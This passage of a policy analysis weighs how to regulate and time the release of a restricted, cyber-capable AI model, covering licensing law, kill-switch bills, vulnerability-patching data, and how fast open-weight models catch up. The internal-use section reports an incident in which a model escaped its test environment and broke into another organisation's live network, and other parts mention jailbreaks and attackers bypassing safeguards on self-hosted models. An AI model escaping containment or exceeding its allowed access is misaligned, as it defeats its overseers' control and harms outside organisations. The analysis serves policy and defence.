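Courts may take years to decide whether model weights are speech, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections from the start. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that ruling, the censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short fixed time, the court had to decide promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected.

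The June letter would have failed on all three points. It remained in force until the department chose to change it, no court reviewed it, and Anthropic had to apply for permission. Adding these protections would slow the government somewhat, but they might keep courts from striking down the licensing system if they later decided that models are speech.

### A statutory route

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and access to the courts, and would consider letting Congress override a restriction. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill, and an earlier section describes its emergency orders.

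| | June 2026 letter | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and control of an emerging technology | Imminent catastrophic risk, defined by deaths, injuries or financial damage |
| Who can lose access | Foreign persons; in practice, everyone | Whichever people, uses or channels the order names |
| Warning | Disputed; the letter took effect on receipt | Normally notice and a chance to fix the problem |
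| Duration | Until the department withdrew it | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Appeal | A customer's lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | A hearing, a decision within 30 days of the request, then the courts |

The bill's main advantage is that an order could address the danger directly. The Secretary could suspend only the model's cyber functions until Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, so accountants and foreign hospitals could keep using the model. The publicly known evidence shows a handful of minor, previously known flaws, which would probably not meet the bill's standard for an emergency order, though officials may have had secret evidence of something worse.

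The deadlines are weaker, because a developer could wait 30 days for the decision it needs before it can bring most court challenges, and the whole June episode lasted only 18 days. For a model already in wide use, a better law would require written reasons within a day or two and let a judge review the order within a week. Officials could still act immediately in an emergency, but they would soon have to defend their evidence.

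Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would amend the Homeland Security Act instead. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The bill would probably not have covered Fable, since nobody had reported such an incident.

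Any of these laws would need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed four criteria: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. An agency such as CAISI should score jailbreaks, because developers have an interest in low scores.

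The Commerce Department could publish some rules without waiting for Congress, if its reading of export law is correct. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary control category that would state which technical features of a model require a licence. Such rules can take effect quickly, as BIS's November rule on remote access to advanced chips did on the day it was published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A similar test for AI models would miss individuals and well-hidden front companies, but a developer could check its business customers' headquarters and owners without asking every employee for a passport.

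## Judging whether restriction improves security

Restricting a model can improve security in two ways. It can give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model, and it can stop attacks that no other tool would have made possible. Both benefits depend on what would have happened under a general release. Refusing a thief's request prevents nothing if the thief could have got the same exploit from a free model, and early access makes no difference if the software maker would have fixed the flaw that month anyway.

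Finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Until then, attackers have a reason to steal the list of unrepaired flaws.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In May 2026, a month into the project, Anthropic reported that its roughly fifty partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The head start was meant for these partners, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of the 10,000 flaws they have repaired.

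More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in it. The table compares the November figures with those from May. The May counts of reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026).

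| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed after review | 1,587 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. Nobody has had time yet to report many of the confirmed flaws.

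Between the two dates, reports grew by about 650 a month and patches by about 100, so the number of reported but unrepaired flaws tripled. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it had sent many of the reports only recently, it had probably missed some unannounced repairs, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was weaker by November. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

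Outsiders have questioned the figures. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger of individual flaws. The dashboard counted 421 patches, but the ledger counted 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also doubts that Anthropic's rate of false alarms is as low as reported, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weak, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can count as withdrawn just because someone edited its details. But Anthropic later lowered three of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates,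 so the counts did need checking.

The severity ratings matter more for judging the project. If only about half of the flaws are serious, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, and finding it is also less impressive.

### How much Mythos added

Some of these flaws might have been found without a restricted model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check.

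In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence, treating finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and extended the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had put the two models level, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

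In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a clear gain, which was largest on simulated attacks with many steps.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits had probably increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Its practical advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter,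 which saves reviewers' time.

Attackers without Mythos lacked an unusually good tool for writing exploits, but defenders without it could still find many flaws with public models. The evidence therefore supports limits on exploit writing more strongly than limits on scanning code for flaws.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

The head start ends when attackers can run an equally good model without effective safeguards, which usually means an open-weight one. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag by finding the closed model that performs most like the best open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten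 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to estimate a gap of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3.

In December an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the older ones (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, though neither model completed the hardest network. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

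The lag between model releases overstates the head start of anyone who gets access late. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker. The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of about seven months, but an organisation that joined in June had about five, and a security firm admitted through the programme that opened in October had one or two at most.

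The gap also depends on the task. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI tested the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi never produced an exploit that let it run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi took over all of a simulated company network. The December tests also used simulated networks, so defenders may have longer than those tests suggest before open-weight models can write exploits for well-protected software such as browsers.

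Measures of general ability are a poor guide to how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind overall, while CAISI's overall comparison put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). For hacking, five to seven months seems a reasonable estimate on the evidence from late 2026.

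### An illustration: 6,000 confirmed flaws

Suppose defenders have confirmed F flaws and patch P of them each month, and rivals catch up after T months. The number still open at that point is

R = F − P × T

or zero if defenders finish early. With 6,000 flaws, 500 patches a month and eight months, defenders repair 4,000 and 2,000 remain open. The first number is close to Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws, but the other two are more optimistic than the evidence above. The table changes one number at a time.

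| Change | Flaws | Patches a month | Months | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6,000 | 500 | 8 | 2,000 |
| A quarter more flaws | 7,500 | 500 | 8 | 3,500 |
| A quarter fewer patches | 6,000 | 375 | 8 | 3,000 |
| A quarter less time | 6,000 | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Patching at the dashboard's rate | 6,000 | 100 | 8 | 5,200 |
| Rivals catch up in five months | 6,000 | 500 | 5 | 3,500 |
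| Nearly all 37,966 possible flaws are real | 36,000 | 500 | 8 | 32,000 |

For equal percentage changes, the total number of flaws has the largest effect on how many stay open. The patching rate and the length of the head start have equal effects, because only their product counts. But the realistic ranges of these three inputs are very different. Measured lags in hacking ability run from about four months, which would leave 4,000 flaws open, to about seven months, which would leave 2,500. The patching rate could be a fifth of the assumed 500 a month, and the total number of flaws could be six times as large as assumed.

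Nobody can change how many flaws the software started with, so raising the patching rate is usually the best way to improve the outcome. The rate also determines how much a longer restriction helps. An extra month lets defenders repair another 500 flaws in the starting case, but only 100 at the dashboard's rate. The 6,000 repairs would take five years at the dashboard's rate, eight months at 750 a month, and five months at 1,200 a month.

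Users also take time to install patches. If they need two months for each one, they will have installed only the patches from the first six months when rivals catch up, and 3,000 flaws will remain exposed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. This did not require Mythos-level ability, so part of the danger arrived before the head start ended.

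The formula treats every flaw as equally dangerous, which is too pessimistic if maintainers repair the worst first. Suppose half of the 6,000 flaws are serious. At 500 patches a month, maintainers could repair all 3,000 serious flaws in six months. At 100 a month, they would have repaired only 800 after eight months. The formula is too optimistic in another way, because attackers may find flaws that defenders have missed.

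### Controls on published weights

Export controls can stop an American company from sending its weights abroad, and might stop it from publishing them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work after the weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

The largest open-weight models need specialised hardware, so limits on advanced chips and rented computing power can make it harder to train the next model or run thousands of copies of the present one. These limits do little to stop a small attack. At the rate of $42 per success in AISI's tests, 100 successful attacks would cost $4,200. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

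A government could also ban the use of a dangerous model after it is published. Tech Policy Press quotes the usual objection that legitimate American users would obey such a ban while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". It replies that safety reviews need to be able to stop dangerous models, and compares the objection to an argument against gun control. A ban could keep the model off large hosting services and deter some careless criminals. It would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service, and it would take the model away from defenders.

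An American rule would miss most of the leading open-weight models because they are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the June order against Anthropic was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have been one of several reasons for its withdrawal.

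#### If China holds back its strongest models

China's decisions could do more to lengthen the head start. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also stressed security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Moonshot already waited a few weeks after releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October before publishing its weights.

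If Chinese developers kept their strongest weights private for another four months, rivals in the illustration would catch up after twelve months instead of eight. Defenders patching 500 flaws a month would then have time to fix them all. At 100 a month, they would fix only 400 more in the extra time, leaving 4,800 open.

Defenders would gain the longer head start mainly over criminals and states without strong models of their own. Chinese intelligence agencies could presumably still use a model that Beijing had kept from the public. Criminals might also get access through Moonshot's own servers if its safeguards were weak. Some defenders would lose a useful tool, since an open-weight model is often the best one that a hospital or researcher excluded from restricted models can get.

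### Whether restriction has prevented attacks

No one has published a count of the attacks that the limits on Mythos prevented. A rise in attacks once similar models became available could be a sign that the limits had prevented some, but the evidence so far is mixed.

In September, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported no increase in the use of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Criminals were doing well enough with years-old flaws. If that is right, withholding a zero-day tool from ordinary criminals prevented little in the short term, because they did not need it. GPT-5.5 had also been on sale since the spring without causing a catastrophe, although it was weaker than Mythos at exploiting flaws and had safeguards.

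Other reports suggest the danger is growing. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions suspected Chinese attackers who had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. In October, so many critical flaws came to light that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert, an advocate of open models, treats this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But Lambert also thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working, since they are finding and fixing more flaws.

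Counting disclosed flaws cannot establish whether restriction improves security, because the count rises when defenders search harder as well as when attackers do. A better measure would be the number of successful break-ins through flaws that only a restricted model could have found or exploited. To count these, investigators would have to identify the tool each attacker used, which they often can't do.

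### The costs, and some replies

Restriction most immediately harms defenders who don't have access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limited to "a few major technology companies". Even after it expanded, its members were a tiny fraction of the organisations that need to protect themselves.

The illustration can show when this cost outweighs the benefit. Suppose general release would let so many more defenders take part that they patched 1,000 flaws a month instead of 500. They would make the first 4,000 repairs in four months rather than eight, but attackers would have the new model during those four months. The restriction is better only if an unrepaired flaw is less than half as dangerous while attackers have to rely on older tools. More generally, let r be the monthly number of repairs under restriction and g the number under general release. If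 a is the danger of an open flaw with the older tools, as a share of its danger with the new model, restriction is better when

a < r / g

The length of the head start affects how much is gained or lost, but not which policy is better. This assumes that the new model's safeguards would not stop attackers after a general release, and that repairs continue at the faster rate under either policy once rivals catch up.

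Nobody has measured these quantities, but the evidence gives some idea of them. Epoch AI's review suggests that *a* is fairly low for flaws that are hard to exploit, because earlier models rarely produced exploits that ran an attacker's code. For the old, easily exploited flaws that Sanabria describes, *a* is close to one, so keeping Mythos from attackers would achieve almost nothing.

The ratio r / g probably depends on who owns the code. Volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so a general release would not speed up their repairs much. Companies can repair their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. This is a strong argument for giving companies wide access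 to scanning and repair while restricting exploit writing, which is roughly what Anthropic has done since August. More money and staff for maintainers would help under any release policy. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

#### Allied countries

Foreign customers also risk losing access if the US government cuts them off. After the June order, Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models so that customers could "control their fate", and argues that the lost trust will be hard to rebuild. If a French hospital switches to a Chinese open-weight model for this reason, the American developer can no longer monitor misuse there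 or warn the hospital of a stolen password.

Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that this damage came from an order covering almost every foreigner, and that a staged release can include foreign members, as Glasswing already did by then. But an ally deciding which model to depend on will also consider what the government could do next. Just Security questions whether controlling access to technology still preserves American leadership as well as policymakers assume.

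Hedlin wants the United States to develop its own safer open-weight models. This might make allies less dependent on Chinese developers, but users who host the models themselves could still get around the safeguards, a problem CAISI notes with open-weight models in general.

#### Concentrated power

Early access also gives an organisation an advantage over its competitors. A large software company can repair its products months before a smaller competitor, then advertise them as safer. The company can also use the better model for ordinary programming, unless the developer limits it to security work and checks that the limit is followed.

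Anthropic holds a particularly sensitive collection of possible software flaws. By November its models had flagged almost 38,000, of which maintainers had patched 629. A thief who copied the rest would get much of what the restriction was meant to keep from attackers, without needing the model. Publishing them all at once would be worse, and outside review firms do some of the work. Anthropic could still reduce the risk by searching no faster than people can check and fix what it finds, at least in software that few others are scanning.

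Developers can limit the commercial advantage of early access by keeping the restriction short, publishing the criteria and offering scanning services to organisations outside the programme. These measures would not give outsiders any influence over who gets access first, which would require a public decision process or a right of appeal.

#### Use inside the developer

Release rules apply when a developer gives a model to someone else, but a model can do harm before then. Booz Allen describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Customer checks could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

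A longer restriction may increase this risk if the developer keeps using its strongest model internally while outsiders have little experience of how it behaves. But releasing the model sooner would not make the test environment safer. Developers need separate rules for internal use, such as stronger isolation, limits on network access and a way to stop a model quickly. A law that covered only releases would leave these rules to each company.

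### Measuring the effects

No one has measured how many users installed the patches from Glasswing, how many attacks the restriction prevented, how many flaws the excluded defenders would have repaired, or how much security allied countries lost. These effects would decide whether the restriction improved security.

Staged release makes it possible to measure some of this. Researchers could compare how quickly Glasswing's April and June members repaired serious flaws during the weeks when only the April group had the model. They would have to allow for the April group's larger security teams and for any public models the June group used during those weeks. For the next model, if each stage was too small to admit all of several similar applicants, the developer could choose at random which to admit first. It would need to record every applicant's unrepaired flaws before the first stage began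 and count installed patches as well as published ones.
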